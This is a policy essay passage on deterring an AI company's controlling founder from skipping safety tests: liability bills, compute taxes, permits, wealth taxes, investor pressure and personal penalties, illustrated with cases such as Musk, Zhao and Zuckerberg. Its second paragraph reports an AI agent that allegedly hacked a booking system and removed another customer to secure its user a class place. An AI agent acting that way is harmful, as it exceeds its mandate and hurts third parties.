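Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argued that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that AI companies impose risks on other people. He was responding to three researchers who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived. A regulator has to know which test to require, while liability leaves that choice to the company, which knows its models best. This is an advantage if the person choosing wants to avoid paying damages, but much less of one at the example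 company, where the founder may know which test is needed and skip it anyway.

Existing law may not settle who pays when an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, does something nobody asked for. Axios described an Australian who told his agent to get him into a fitness class that was already full. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user, the company that built the agent and the developer of the underlying model could each blame the others.

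Several proposals in Congress would put more of the responsibility on developers:

- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would hold them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*.
- A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, under both civil and criminal law (Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*).
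- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported.
- The AI LEAD Act would let individuals and state attorneys general sue in federal court over defective design or a failure to warn. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) notes that it also allows strict liability claims.

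None of these bills had become law by early December 2026, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will have to start again. They would mostly help victims win lawsuits, which makes the company more likely to pay, but the founder would still bear two cents of each dollar. The criminal part of the Hawley and Murphy bill could affect him much more if prosecutors could use it against him personally.

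From 9 December 2026, the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to defective software, including AI. But only individuals can claim under it, so a business hacked by an AI agent would have to claim under another law. The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in a wider range of cases.

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) offers some theoretical support for making developers liable instead of their customers. It models a professional, such as a doctor, who relies on an AI system that may give false answers. The doctor cannot see how much the developer has invested in accuracy, so only the threat of liability makes the developer invest. Making the doctor liable works better only when it is essential that she check the answers. However, the model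 assumes that the developer wants profit.

### Should AI companies pay less because they give so much away?

One objection to heavy liability is that AI companies keep only a small part of the benefit they create. Suppose a new model would bring society $30 billion in benefits, of which the company would keep $5 billion. If the model's expected harm is $10 billion, society would gain $20 billion on balance. But if the company had to pay for all the harm, it would expect to lose $5 billion, so it would not release the model.

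Nottingham reports the reply that the government should charge the company for the harm and subsidise the benefit separately. With a $6 billion subsidy, the company would expect to make $1 billion and would release the model. It could also save $5 billion in expected damages by running a test that halved the risk. If the government waived liability instead, the company would make $5 billion without the test and gain nothing by running it. Nottingham's reader added that somebody always pays for the harm, and that being a public benefit corporation shouldn't reduce a company's share.

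The reply is sound for a company that wants profit, though officials would have to estimate the benefit as well as the harm. The subsidy could backfire with a founder who wants to be first. It would give his company more money for chips and researchers, and he will mind paying damages less if the company has more to spare.

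## Taxes, permits and investor pressure

A subsidy gives the founder of the example company more money for chips and researchers, and a tax leaves him with less. A Pigouvian tax equals the harm an activity does to others. If a factory's smoke does $50 of damage per tonne, the factory pays $50 per tonne, and its owner will clean up whenever that costs less than the tax. The government collects the tax whether or not anyone breaks a rule or falls ill, so the owner is much less likely to avoid paying through luck than he would be with a fine or a lawsuit.

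### Taxing a training run

Suppose the example company is planning a training run that will cost $10 billion and should earn $11 billion. Officials put the expected harm to other people at $2 billion, so they impose a 20% tax on the cost. The company would now spend $12 billion to earn $11 billion. A leader who wants only profit will cancel the run, and he should, because the expected harm is twice the profit before tax.

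The founder would pay $0.2 billion of his own money to be first with this model. With a 2% stake, he bears only $20 million of the company's $1 billion loss, so he goes ahead. The tax affects him as a fine would if the company were certain to pay it. To deter him, it must exceed the run's $1 billion profit plus $10 billion, which is his personal gain divided by his stake. That total is 110% of the run's cost. If, on top of his stake, he values each dollar the company holds at eight cents of his own money (r = 0.08), a tax above 30% of the run's cost is enough.

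| Leader | Tax rate needed to stop the run |
|---|---|
| Wants only profit | Above 10% |
| Wants to be first, owns the whole company | Above 12% |
| Wants to be first, owns 2%, r = 0.08 | Above 30% |
| Wants to be first, owns 2%, r = 0 | Above 110% |

The founder still has to find the money. With a tax of just under 110%, the company would need almost $21 billion for a run that earned $11 billion. Nobody would lend that much against this project alone, so he would have to take it from the rest of the business, which has revenue of $50 billion a year and other expenses to cover. If he can spend only $10 billion, a 20% tax leaves about $8.3 billion for the run itself, so the model will be smaller even though he still wants to build it.

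Computing power is the obvious thing to tax because companies pay for it and utilities record the electricity it uses. Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that separating AI from other computing is much harder, and that companies may move to places with lower taxes. Computing power is also only a rough guide to danger. Safety tests use it too, so a simple tax would make testing more expensive, while exempting tests would tempt companies to relabel ordinary work as testing.

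### Permits and the highest bidder

A government can instead fix the total amount of an activity and let companies trade the right to do it. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) describes how this works for pollution. Each year the government issues a limited number of allowances and heavily penalises any company that emits more than its allowances cover. Companies that can cut pollution cheaply do so and sell their spare allowances to others. Governments often give allowances away, sometimes in proportion to past emissions. A company that used to emit 100 tonnes might receive allowances for 90.

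Bornstein and Bedi want a similar system for the computing that companies use to run AI models for customers. They aim to save energy and help smaller firms compete, not to prevent catastrophes.

Suppose a system of this kind covered training, and a permit for one $10 billion run came up for sale. A rival who wants only profit would pay at most $1 billion for it, since that is what the run would earn. The example company's founder would have it pay up to $11 billion, so he would outbid the rival.

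Economists usually see it as an advantage that permits go to whoever values them most. For carbon dioxide this does little harm, because a tonne warms the planet equally whoever emits it. But a training run may be much more dangerous under a leader who skips tests. The founder is also bidding mostly with other people's money, and would stop bidding at $1.2 billion if he owned the whole company.

Restricting permit trading in such cases has theoretical support. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* finds that fixed limits can be more efficient than tradable ones when the regulated goods are not perfect substitutes. Training runs at a careful company and a careless one are probably poor substitutes.

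A leader who wants to be first because he takes safety seriously might also outbid everyone, and trading would then give the permit to a responsible buyer. Officials can't tell from the price which kind of leader he is. They could let only companies that had passed specified tests buy permits, or limit how many one company could hold. Even without such conditions, the cap would limit the total amount of training, which a tax cannot guarantee.

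### When a fixed limit works better than a price

The economist Martin Weitzman asked in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) when a government should set a price and when it should set an amount. The choice matters because officials don't know all the costs and benefits exactly. If they did, he argued, it would make no difference, because every amount has a price that would produce it.

Suppose officials think companies should use 50 units of computing power a year for training, and that a tax of $50 million per unit will achieve this. The value to companies of one more unit falls by $1 million with each unit they use. But officials may have underestimated or overestimated this value by $10 million per unit, in which case companies will use 60 or 40 units respectively.

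Suppose the harm from one more unit rises steeply, by $3 million with each unit. If companies value computing power more than officials expected, the best amount is 52.5 units. The tax results in 60, which is 7.5 too many, while a fixed limit of 50 is 2.5 too few. If that harm instead rises by a third of a million dollars with each unit, the best amount is 57.5, and the tax comes closer than the limit.

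Weitzman expressed the advantage of a price over a fixed limit as

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

C″ is how fast the cost of each further unit of restraint rises, and σ² measures the officials' uncertainty about that cost. B″ is how fast the benefit of each further unit changes, and it is negative because the first cuts prevent the most harm. The fixed limit is better when the benefit of each further unit falls faster than its cost rises. In the steep example, Δ is minus $100 million, so the expected loss to society from choosing the tax over the limit is $100 million.

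Weitzman gave the example of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price per flight would be efficient in the narrow sense that the cheapest planes would fly. But too few might turn up, which would be a disaster, so it is better to order the flights.

Hidden motives make the effect of a price harder to predict. In a footnote, Weitzman showed that a fixed limit gains a further advantage when officials are unsure how strongly producers will respond to a price. An official who can't tell what the founder wants doesn't know whether stopping the training run will take a tax of 11% or 111%. A fixed limit doesn't require the official to know. Weitzman assumed that all producers maximise profit, so applying his result to founders who don't extends it, but their motives add the kind of uncertainty the footnote describes.

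The small number of leading AI companies is another reason to prefer a limit to a price. With many independent producers, some will respond to a price more than expected and others less, and the errors partly cancel out. They cancel out much less among a handful of companies using similar technology.

Nobody knows how steeply the harm from AI training increases as training grows. Electricity bills near data centres probably rise fairly steadily with use, so a tax suits that harm. The danger from a model that can help someone build a weapon may appear suddenly, in which case a limit is safer if officials set it at the right level. A limit is no better than a tax if the only penalty for breaking it is a fine.

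### Proposals for AI

Most proposals to tax AI are meant to pay for its side effects or share its profits. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use, and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that reflects their energy use. Other economists have proposed taxing computing power itself or tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models process and companies sell. Bornstein and Bedi mention taxes on the number of calculations a company performs, and a proposed charge of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres. Under that charge, a $10 billion training run that drew a gigawatt for six months would owe about $230 million. That is little more than 2% of the run's cost, too little to stop even a leader who wanted only profit.

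Taxes have a political advantage in the United States. Congress can pass them by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas most other laws need 60 of the 100 senators to overcome a filibuster.

A tax or cap on computing power would become less effective as companies learned to build more capable models with less of it. Bornstein and Bedi welcome this, because they want efficiency. They argue that American restrictions on chip exports pushed DeepSeek to find ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost. The same example suggests that legislators who want to limit what models can do would need to revise the tax or cap frequently.

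Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time, stock-based tax on large AI companies to start a public investment fund. Unlike a cash tax, a tax paid in voting shares can dilute a founder's voting power. In the example company, the founder owns two of every 100 shares. His shares have 51 votes each and the rest have one, so he has 102 votes against 98. If the company gave a public fund five new one-vote shares for every existing 100, the other shareholders would have 103 votes and he would lose his majority, although his stake would fall in value by less than $1 billion. However, the officials running the fund might want profits as much as any other investor. The tax also would not weaken the control of Anthropic's co-founders, because new stock cannot dilute their Class F share.

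### California's tax on billionaires

A tax on a founder's own wealth affects him more directly than a tax on his company, which falls mainly on the other shareholders. In November 2026 Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion, intended mostly to pay for health care. A founder would have owed the same amount whether or not his company tested its models, so the tax would not have made any founder more careful. But the campaign is useful evidence of how founders behave when a tax might force them to sell shares.

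Many technology investors feared that California would value founders' stakes by their votes. The Tax Foundation, a research group critical of the measure, warned in an early analysis that this could break up controlling interests. The version that voters saw still included the rule, but not for publicly traded assets, which tax officials would have presumed to be worth their market price, according to the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*. For other businesses, officials would have presumed that an owner's share was at least as large as the owner's share of the votes, unless the owner or the state produced clear and convincing evidence that this was badly wrong.

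If the example company were listed, its founder would owe 5% of $20 billion, or $1 billion. If it were private and had recently raised money at a $1 trillion valuation, he would be presumed to own 51% of it. He would then owe $25.5 billion, more than his whole stake is worth, unless he could prove that he owned only 2%.

The rule was less clear about founders' special shares in listed companies, which are not themselves traded. Walczak, in *Yes, the California Wealth Tax Could Tax Voting Interests*, argued that such shares were not publicly traded assets under the measure's definition, though he accepted that its drafters had not meant to tax votes. Sosa (2026), in *The architects of California's wealth tax idea want to clarify some things*, reported that the drafters replied in a letter that nobody would pay tax on more than the market value of their holdings. The drafters had a fair case,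 because the definition also covered assets whose value the tax board could readily establish by similar means, and a special share becomes an ordinary one when sold. The measure failed before any court had to decide the question.

Some founders began moving out of California long before the vote. The tax would have applied to people who lived there on 1 January 2026, so anyone hoping to avoid it had to leave by then. Reason's *How the Billionaire Tax Could Make California Poorer* (2026), an opinion piece against the tax, cites researchers who counted six departures by the end of 2025, including those of Larry Page and Sergey Brin of Google. The economists Boll, Saez and Zucman wrote in *California Billionaires* (July 2026) that the two were still considering leaving. Saez had advised on the measure's design. In either case, moving out of the state does not reduce a founder's voting control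 of his company.

*Silicon Valley's richest outspent supporters more than 10 to one* (Hong, 2026) reports that opponents spent $378.4 million to defeat the tax measure and back rival proposals, while its supporters raised $33.5 million. Brin alone gave about $102 million. Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% and approved a separate measure that may block similar taxes in future.

The spending doesn't prove that the founders were protecting their control, because someone facing a $10 billion tax bill could sensibly spend $102 million on financial grounds alone if it cut the chance of paying by slightly more than one percentage point. It also doesn't prove that money decided the result. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) notes that Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the state's medical association also opposed the tax. But legislators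 who propose a heavy tax on AI companies should expect a similar campaign against it.

### Would founders have had to sell control?

The fear of a forced sale had some basis, because founders tend to keep almost all their wealth in their own companies. Boll and colleagues estimated that 97% of the wealth of California's four richest people came from shares in companies they had founded or still ran. Such a founder has to sell shares or borrow to pay a bill of several billion dollars.

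Selling shares threatens a leader's control much less when his shares carry extra votes. If Mark Zuckerberg had sold a twentieth of his Meta shares to pay the tax, his share of the votes would have fallen from 61% to about 60%. Income tax on the sale might have forced him to sell closer to a twelfth, leaving him with about 59%. He would have had to sell about a third of his shares to lose his majority.

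The example company's founder has no such margin. If the company were listed and he sold a twentieth of his shares to raise $1 billion, his share of the votes would fall from 51% to 49.7%. Proposition 40 would have let him pay the tax in five annual instalments, with a yearly charge of 7.5% on the unpaid balance. The charges would have added $150 million, which is cheap if control is worth $3 billion to him, but he would still have had to borrow or find the cash elsewhere.

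Zuckerberg told Meta that he might leave California because the tax could force him to sell voting shares, according to Reuters' *Meta strikes deal to keep Zuckerberg in California after wealth tax concerns* (2026). He raised this in September 2026, too late to escape Proposition 40 by moving, so he may have been worried about later taxes or looking for a better deal. In October, Meta agreed to give him new non-voting Class C shares, and he promised to stay for eight years. He can sell a fifth of them immediately, equal to 10% of his whole financial stake. That would raise about twice his likely tax bill without reducing his votes.

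ABC News' *Zuckerberg makes deal with Meta to help him pay billionaire tax* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg can sell the new shares for any reason. The figures imply that these shares make up half of his stake. If he could eventually sell them all, he would own about 7% of Meta and still have 61% of the votes. A tax aimed at his wealth would then have helped widen the gap between his voting power and his financial stake, the same gap that makes a fine on the company so weak. Meta's directors approved the deal, but Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace them.

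A legislature could instead deliberately tax the gap between a founder's votes and his equity. The founder of the example company has 51% of the votes and 2% of the equity, a gap of 49 percentage points. Since the company is worth $1 trillion, the taxable amount would be $490 billion. A 1% tax on that amount would cost him $4.9 billion of his own money, which may be more than control is worth to him, and he could avoid it by exchanging his special shares for ordinary ones. Officials would not need to guess his motives or put a value on his votes. But he might keep control by contract, as Liang Wenfeng does through DeepSeek's investment partnership, or persuade the company to pay the tax for him. If the tax worked, it would shift power to shareholders who may be no more cautious than he is.

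### A founder who needs money for chips

Investors who cannot outvote a founder can sell their shares. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal, cites a $214 billion fall in the company's value in October 2025, after investors became alarmed by its spending on AI. Zuckerberg's share of that loss was about $29 billion on paper, far more than any fine he has faced. A year later Meta was creating new shares, partly to raise money for more AI infrastructure. The fall evidently did not make him give up the plan, though this does not prove that he ignored the loss, since he may have expected the price to recover.

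A low share price restrains a founder more when his company has to sell new shares. The example company can issue just under four new one-vote shares for every existing 100 before its founder loses his voting majority. If the company were worth $1 trillion, those shares would raise almost $40 billion. If the share price halved, he could raise only half as much without losing control. Exclusion from a stock index also matters more then. If it lowered the price by 5%, he could raise only about $38 billion. But index rules can also help him, because funds that must buy every company in an index will supply money regardless of how he runs his company.

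Nonvoting shares remove most of this restraint. Meta says its new class of nonvoting shares will help it pay for data centres, acquisitions and staff, and selling them will not dilute Zuckerberg's votes. Investors can still refuse to buy or insist on a lower price.

Investors' refusal matters most to a founder whose existing business cannot pay for the next model. If investors had to supply all the money for the $10 billion training run, a 20% tax would probably stop it even if he wanted to go ahead, because they would put in $12 billion and get back $11 billion. If he could pay from profits, or find one rich backer who shared his ambition, he could ignore the investors who refused.

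Lenders can also set conditions. A bank could demand immediate repayment of its loan if the company released a model without the required test. It would have reason to include this condition if the law made skipping the test expensive enough to put the loan at risk. Bornstein and Bedi suggest a state-run version, in which an AI company pays a deposit and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. A founder who is short of money for chips would hate to have several billion dollars locked away, even if he didn't care about his personal wealth.

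The same shortage can make him hurry. Suppose the example company borrows $50 billion for data centres at 8% interest. It then owes $1 billion in interest every three months. If a safety test delays a new model by three months, the company must find that $1 billion before the model earns anything. Investors who bought shares expecting the company to beat its rivals will also want the model out quickly. Investors worried about safety could slow him down by withholding part of the money until the test results arrive.

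## Penalties that fall on the leader personally

Investors and lenders can restrain the founder of the example company only while he needs their money. A penalty on the founder himself can work even when the company is rich, because he cannot leave other shareholders to bear most of it. Depending on the law, he may lose money, his job, his shareholder votes, his freedom or his reputation.

The founder gains $210 million in all by skipping the safety test, and the authorities have a 50% chance of catching him and winning the case. A personal fine therefore deters him if it exceeds $420 million, whereas a fine on the company would have to exceed $21 billion. Both figures assume he cares about the company's losses only because they reduce his own wealth (r = 0). If r is 0.08, the personal fine must be slightly larger, because he then cares more about the half a billion dollars the company gains.

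| Penalty | Must exceed, r = 0 | Must exceed, r = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine on the company | $21 billion | $5 billion |
| Fine on the founder, if the company repays him | $21 billion | $5 billion |
| Fine on the founder, if it may not | $0.42 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Removal, measured by what his position is worth to him | $0.42 billion | $0.5 billion |

Personal penalties also leave more room for error. If an official underestimates the value of being first by $0.1 billion, a fine on the founder will be $0.2 billion too small, compared with $10 billion for a fine on the company.

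### Who really pays a personal fine

A fine of $420 million on one person is unusual but possible. In 1990 the bond financier Michael Milken agreed to pay $600 million to settle criminal and civil cases. But the AI laws of California, New York and the European Union fine companies, so a legislature would have to add a personal fine and say what officials must prove. The easiest rule to enforce would cover any chief executive who approves a release knowing that a required test is missing.

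The founder's best defence against a personal fine is to have the company pay it. Delaware law lets a company repay an officer's fines and legal costs if he acted in good faith and reasonably believed that he was not acting against the company's interests. A founder who skipped a test to beat a rival could argue that he met this standard. If the company repaid a $420 million fine, he would bear only $8.4 million.

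Some laws and regulators forbid companies from repaying leaders for their fines. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, a company may not pay its officers' fines, directly or indirectly. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) bars financial firms from paying or insuring against the fines it imposes on their staff. The SEC usually requires people who settle with it to promise not to accept repayment.

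A ban is difficult to enforce when the founder chooses the directors. They could obey it and still award him new shares worth $420 million the following year, only 0.042% of the company. A legislature could close this gap by requiring the other shareholders to approve any rise in his pay for some years after a fine.

A personal fine can also threaten his control. If he had to sell shares to pay a fine of more than about $770 million, he would lose his majority of the votes. He could avoid this by borrowing against his remaining shares.

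### Musk's settlement in 2018

In August 2018 Elon Musk tweeted that he could take Tesla private at $420 a share and had secured the funding. The SEC (2018) sued him for fraud, alleging that he had not discussed a price with any potential backer. He settled without admitting or denying the charge. He paid $20 million and stepped down as Tesla's chairman for three years, but remained chief executive. Tesla also paid $20 million, appointed two new independent directors and set up a committee to oversee what he told investors.

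According to Axios' *Elon Musk and the SEC both cave* (2018), Musk had been about to accept a milder deal, under which he would pay $10 million and give up Tesla's chairmanship for two years, but he changed his mind a few hours before signing. The SEC sued, Tesla's shares lost more than $7 billion in value, and he agreed to the harsher terms. Axios' *Elon Musk to pay $20 million, step down as Tesla chair* (2018) reported that the lawsuit could have barred him from serving as an officer or director of any public company for years.

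Musk may have given way because he feared losing his job. But he owned about a fifth of Tesla, so the fall in its share price also cost him about $1.4 billion on paper, or 70 times his fine. Outsiders can't tell whether the threat to his job or the financial loss mattered more to him.

The fine seems to have troubled Musk very little. Asked a few weeks later about the tweet that had cost him $20 million, he answered "Worth It", Citizen Digital's *Tesla’s Elon Musk says tweet that led to $20 million fine* reported. He also bought about 71,000 new shares from Tesla for $20 million. Electrek described the purchase as an indirect way of paying the company's fine, but because he received shares for his money, Tesla's shareholders as a group still bore the cost.

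He fought the supervision for much longer. In 2019 the SEC asked a judge to hold him in contempt over a tweet about car production that no lawyer had approved. He and the SEC then agreed on a more precise list of subjects that needed approval. Musk later tried to end the arrangement, and the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in 2024. This fits the view that managers particularly dislike outside oversight, though he also argued that the arrangement violated his right to free speech.

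After the settlement, the SEC accused him again, this time of cheating Twitter's investors in 2022 by missing a deadline to disclose his growing stake. He agreed to pay $1.5 million, and a judge approved the deal in July 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *U.S. Judge Allows SEC-Musk Deal Despite ‘Significant Misgivings’*). The sum was 1% of the $150 million that investors had allegedly lost (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge approves Musk’s $1.5m SEC Twitter settlement despite ‘red flags’*).

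### Barring a leader from office

The threat Musk faced in 2018 was an officer bar, an order that forbids a person to run or direct a company. American courts can impose one on someone who has committed securities fraud and whose conduct shows he is unfit to serve. Skipping a safety test is not securities fraud, so the SEC would have a case against the example company's founder only if he had misled investors, for instance by saying the company tested every model. A legislature that wanted to bar leaders for breaking safety rules would need to create a separate power.

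If the founder values control at about $3 billion, the risk of losing it would be more than enough to deter him. Even if only one in five successful cases led to him being barred, he would have a 10% chance of losing his position, which would deter him if he valued it above $2.1 billion.

But an officer bar would leave him with 51% of the votes. He could choose directors who would appoint a loyal successor, and phone the successor every morning. If this still got him nine-tenths of what he wanted, the bar would cost him $0.3 billion, and he would skip the test. He could also move the work to a private company, because the SEC's bars cover only public ones. British law is stricter. A court can disqualify a director for up to 15 years, and it is a crime for a disqualified person to help manage a company, even indirectly, without a court's permission. A prosecutor would still have to show that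 the founder's calls amounted to management and not just a shareholder's advice.

The length of the bar also matters. If he discounts the future at 10% a year, losing all his influence for one year would cost him about $270 million, which is too little to deter him, while losing it for two years would cost him about $520 million. One year might be enough if he expected a rival to build the decisive model in that time.

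### Taking away votes

Forcing founders to give up their special votes removes the source of their power. Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the blood-testing company Theranos, gave up hers in a 2018 settlement with the SEC, which had accused her of defrauding investors. She agreed to convert her special shares into ordinary ones, return 18.9 million shares, pay $500,000 and stay out of the management of public companies for ten years. The case is weak evidence about deterrence, because Theranos was already failing and closed later that year.

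American bank regulators can go further and remove someone from the banking industry without his consent, after which he may no longer vote for a bank's directors. They must prove that he committed misconduct, that it harmed or endangered the bank or its depositors or enriched him, and that it involved dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety. No American regulator has this power over the leaders of AI companies.

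In the example company, converting the founder's shares would cut his votes from 51% to 2% without changing his claim to the company's profits. A founder who cared only about money would hardly mind, so the threat works best alongside a fine. A founder might try to avoid conversion by transferring shares to relatives or securing control through a contract, so the law would have to count votes he directs as his own.

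A court could instead order him to sell his shares, as British courts can when someone acquires part of a bank without the regulators' approval. At the example company, this would mean finding buyers for $20 billion of stock. A hurried sale would probably lower the price, and a rival or a foreign government might be the most eager bidder.

### Changpeng Zhao and Binance

Changpeng Zhao's case shows what a founder can keep after a criminal conviction. He founded Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and owned most of it. In November 2023 he pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective programme against money laundering and resigned as chief executive. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Binance and CEO Plead Guilty to Federal Charges in $4B Resolution*, he had told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission". Binance agreed to pay $4.3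 billion and accept an independent monitor for three years.

Zhao himself paid $50 million (Gizmodo, *Binance CEO Pleads Guilty to Money Laundering Violations, Will Step Down*), about 0.1% of his estimated wealth a year later. Prosecutors asked for three years in prison, but the judge gave him four months (Axios, *Binance founder sentenced to 4 months in prison*, 2024).

The plea agreement barred him from leading Binance but did not limit his rights as a shareholder. After his release he told Benny-Morrison and Kadabashy (2024), in *‘The king is back’*, that he did not think he wanted his old job back and that the company's leaders very rarely asked his advice. Even if both statements were true, his controlling stake gave those leaders good reason to consider his wishes without asking. Yi He, a co-founder with whom he has children, also remained an important figure there and became co-chief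 executive in December 2025.

President Donald Trump pardoned Zhao in October 2025. Two months later he held no official role at Binance but was still influential, according to Bloomberg Government's *Binance Weighs US Strategy as Billionaire Zhao Regains Clout* (2025). In November 2026, FintecDaily's profile *探访加密货币大佬赵长鹏* (2026) described him as the majority shareholder, with a fortune estimated at $114 billion.

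A former financial regulator replaced Zhao at Binance, and the company now says it has more than 1,500 compliance staff. But *Binance Is Under Federal Investigation Over Iran Sanctions Again* (Daodu, 2026) reported in September that federal prosecutors are again investigating whether Binance knowingly let money linked to Iran pass through the exchange. They have filed no charges, and Binance denies wrongdoing. *Binance Delayed Firing Executive Flagged in Federal Drug Trafficking Investigations* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that company records show Binance knew of some suspicious transactions before it dismissed the executive and referred its findings to the Justice Department.

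No one can say how much of the improvement came from jailing Zhao, because the company paid its fine and accepted a monitor at the same time. For a leader who values control, it matters more that Zhao permanently lost his title but kept the power to decide what position the owner takes in every dispute.

### Making leaders sign

A leader who has broken a rule often says he did not know. A law can weaken this defence by making him certify in advance that the company has complied. Since 2002 the chief executives of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and one who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years. Mark Zuckerberg accepted a similar duty to certify privacy compliance in Facebook's 2019 settlement.

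Prosecutors still have to prove that the leader knew the certificate was false. Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the 2002 law. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to fraud, but he said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. The SEC, which had a lower standard of proof to meet, later obtained an officer bar against him in a civil settlement.

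A certificate about a safety test can be much simpler than one about a company's accounts. It could state that the company ran a named test on a named model by a certain date, with the results attached. If the founder signed without results to attach, he could hardly claim that his staff had deceived him. He might ask a subordinate to sign, so the law should require the signature of whoever has the final say over releases.

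Britain has a wider system of this kind for finance. The Bank of England's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) traces the regime to the 2008 financial crisis, which showed that senior managers needed to be made accountable. Since 2016, banks have had to get regulators' approval for people in senior roles and give each of them a written statement of responsibilities. To punish a manager for a firm's breach, a regulator must prove that he was responsible for that part of the business and did not take reasonable steps. He can defend himself by showing that he asked the right questions and acted on the answers.

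About 95% of the firms the Bank's regulators surveyed for the evaluation said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* points out that the survey covered 120 firms, less than a tenth of those then under the regime. Firms may also hesitate to criticise a regime to the body that enforces it, and the survey did not measure whether banks took fewer dangerous risks.

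Formal action was rare. Simmons & Simmons' *PRA Report* notes that in about four and a half years, firms reported 16 breaches of conduct rules by senior managers, out of roughly 7,850 managers. The regulator had not formally rejected any applicant. Both figures are hard to interpret. Firms can withdraw a doubtful application before the regulator decides, and reported breaches may be few because managers fear the regime and behave well, or because firms prefer not to report their own bosses.

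The regime's best-known case involved Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. In 2018 regulators fined him £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower, and he kept his job. In 2023 the FCA banned him from senior roles in finance over a misleading letter about his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. He had left Barclays before the ban, and he did not control its board or shareholders.

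In July 2025, HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* proposed lightening the British regime to reduce the burden on firms without undermining high standards. An AI regulator could start with a smaller version that names only the few people who decide whether to train or release a model.

### Prison without proof of knowledge

American law can hold a senior officer criminally responsible for a violation that he did not commit or know about. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with 36,000 employees, when inspectors found rodents in one of its food warehouses. He said he had relied on subordinates to fix the problem. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and $250 fine in *United States v. Park* (1975) because he had the authority to prevent the violation and had not done so.

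Slabe (2026) explains in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that an officer has a defence if he was powerless to prevent the violation. The founder of the example company could never use this defence, because he can order a test whenever he likes. But the doctrine covers laws that protect the public from dangers such as contaminated food, and Congress would have to create a similar AI safety offence before prosecutors could apply the doctrine to him.

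Owners have gone to prison under this doctrine. In 2015 a judge sentenced Austin DeCoster, who owned an egg business, and his son Peter to three months each after the company's eggs infected nearly 2,000 people with salmonella. Both had pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not claim that either man had known the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences. Courts accept such convictions partly because the penalties are light. Slabe notes that the Supreme Court presumes that prosecutors must prove fault when the punishment and stigma are severe.

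Neither the company nor an insurer can serve a prison sentence for the founder. A perceived 10% chance of conviction will deter him if he would pay more than $2.1 billion to avoid prison and its disgrace. Many billionaires might pay that much, but no study has measured this. A founder who lives abroad may think conviction much less likely. According to FintecDaily, Zhao spent years moving between countries in search of a legal system flexible enough for him.

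### Do offenders lose their jobs?

Most executives whom American authorities blame for financial fraud lose their jobs. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation*, followed all 2,206 people whom the SEC and the Justice Department identified as responsible in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, mostly because their companies fired them. They also lost money on their shares and had trouble finding similar work. Some 28% faced criminal charges and penalties, and the jail sentences averaged 4.3 years.

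The figure probably overstates the risk to an executive considering an offence, because it includes only people the authorities caught and chose to pursue. Dismissal may also have made some of them easier to charge, since a company has less reason to defend a manager it has fired.

It is an even poorer guide to founders who control the vote. Karpoff and colleagues found that dismissal was more likely at well-governed companies and where the misconduct had cost shareholders more. Both results suggest that directors and shareholders did much of the punishing, and the founder of the example company can outvote them. Andrew Leone and Michelle Liu's 2010 study of accounting irregularities at founder-managed companies found that only 29% of chief executives left. Some of their cases were less serious than those in the larger study, which may explain part of the difference. A controlling founder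 may therefore keep his job after being disgraced unless the law removes him.

### Shame, honours and seats at the table

Disgrace can still hurt a founder who keeps his job. Suppose he values being first at $200 million, and an official finding that he broke the law would take away all of that satisfaction. If the chance of such a finding is 50%, he would expect to lose $100 million of his $210 million gain from skipping the test, so he would still skip it. But a personal fine would then have to exceed only $220 million to deter him, about half as much as before.

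A government can easily publish a finding against a leader if it has good evidence. The finding is most damaging if the leader has to admit the facts, which Musk did not do in 2018. A leader who admits them can still give his own version later, as Zhao did when he compared his offence to failing to register a company.

A government can withdraw an honour more easily than it can imprison someone, so the penalty is also easier to impose unfairly. In 2012 the British government stripped Fred Goodwin of his knighthood for his part in the near-collapse of the Royal Bank of Scotland, which he had led. No court had convicted him of anything, and critics said he was a scapegoat for a whole industry. There is no good evidence that his losing the knighthood made other bankers more careful.

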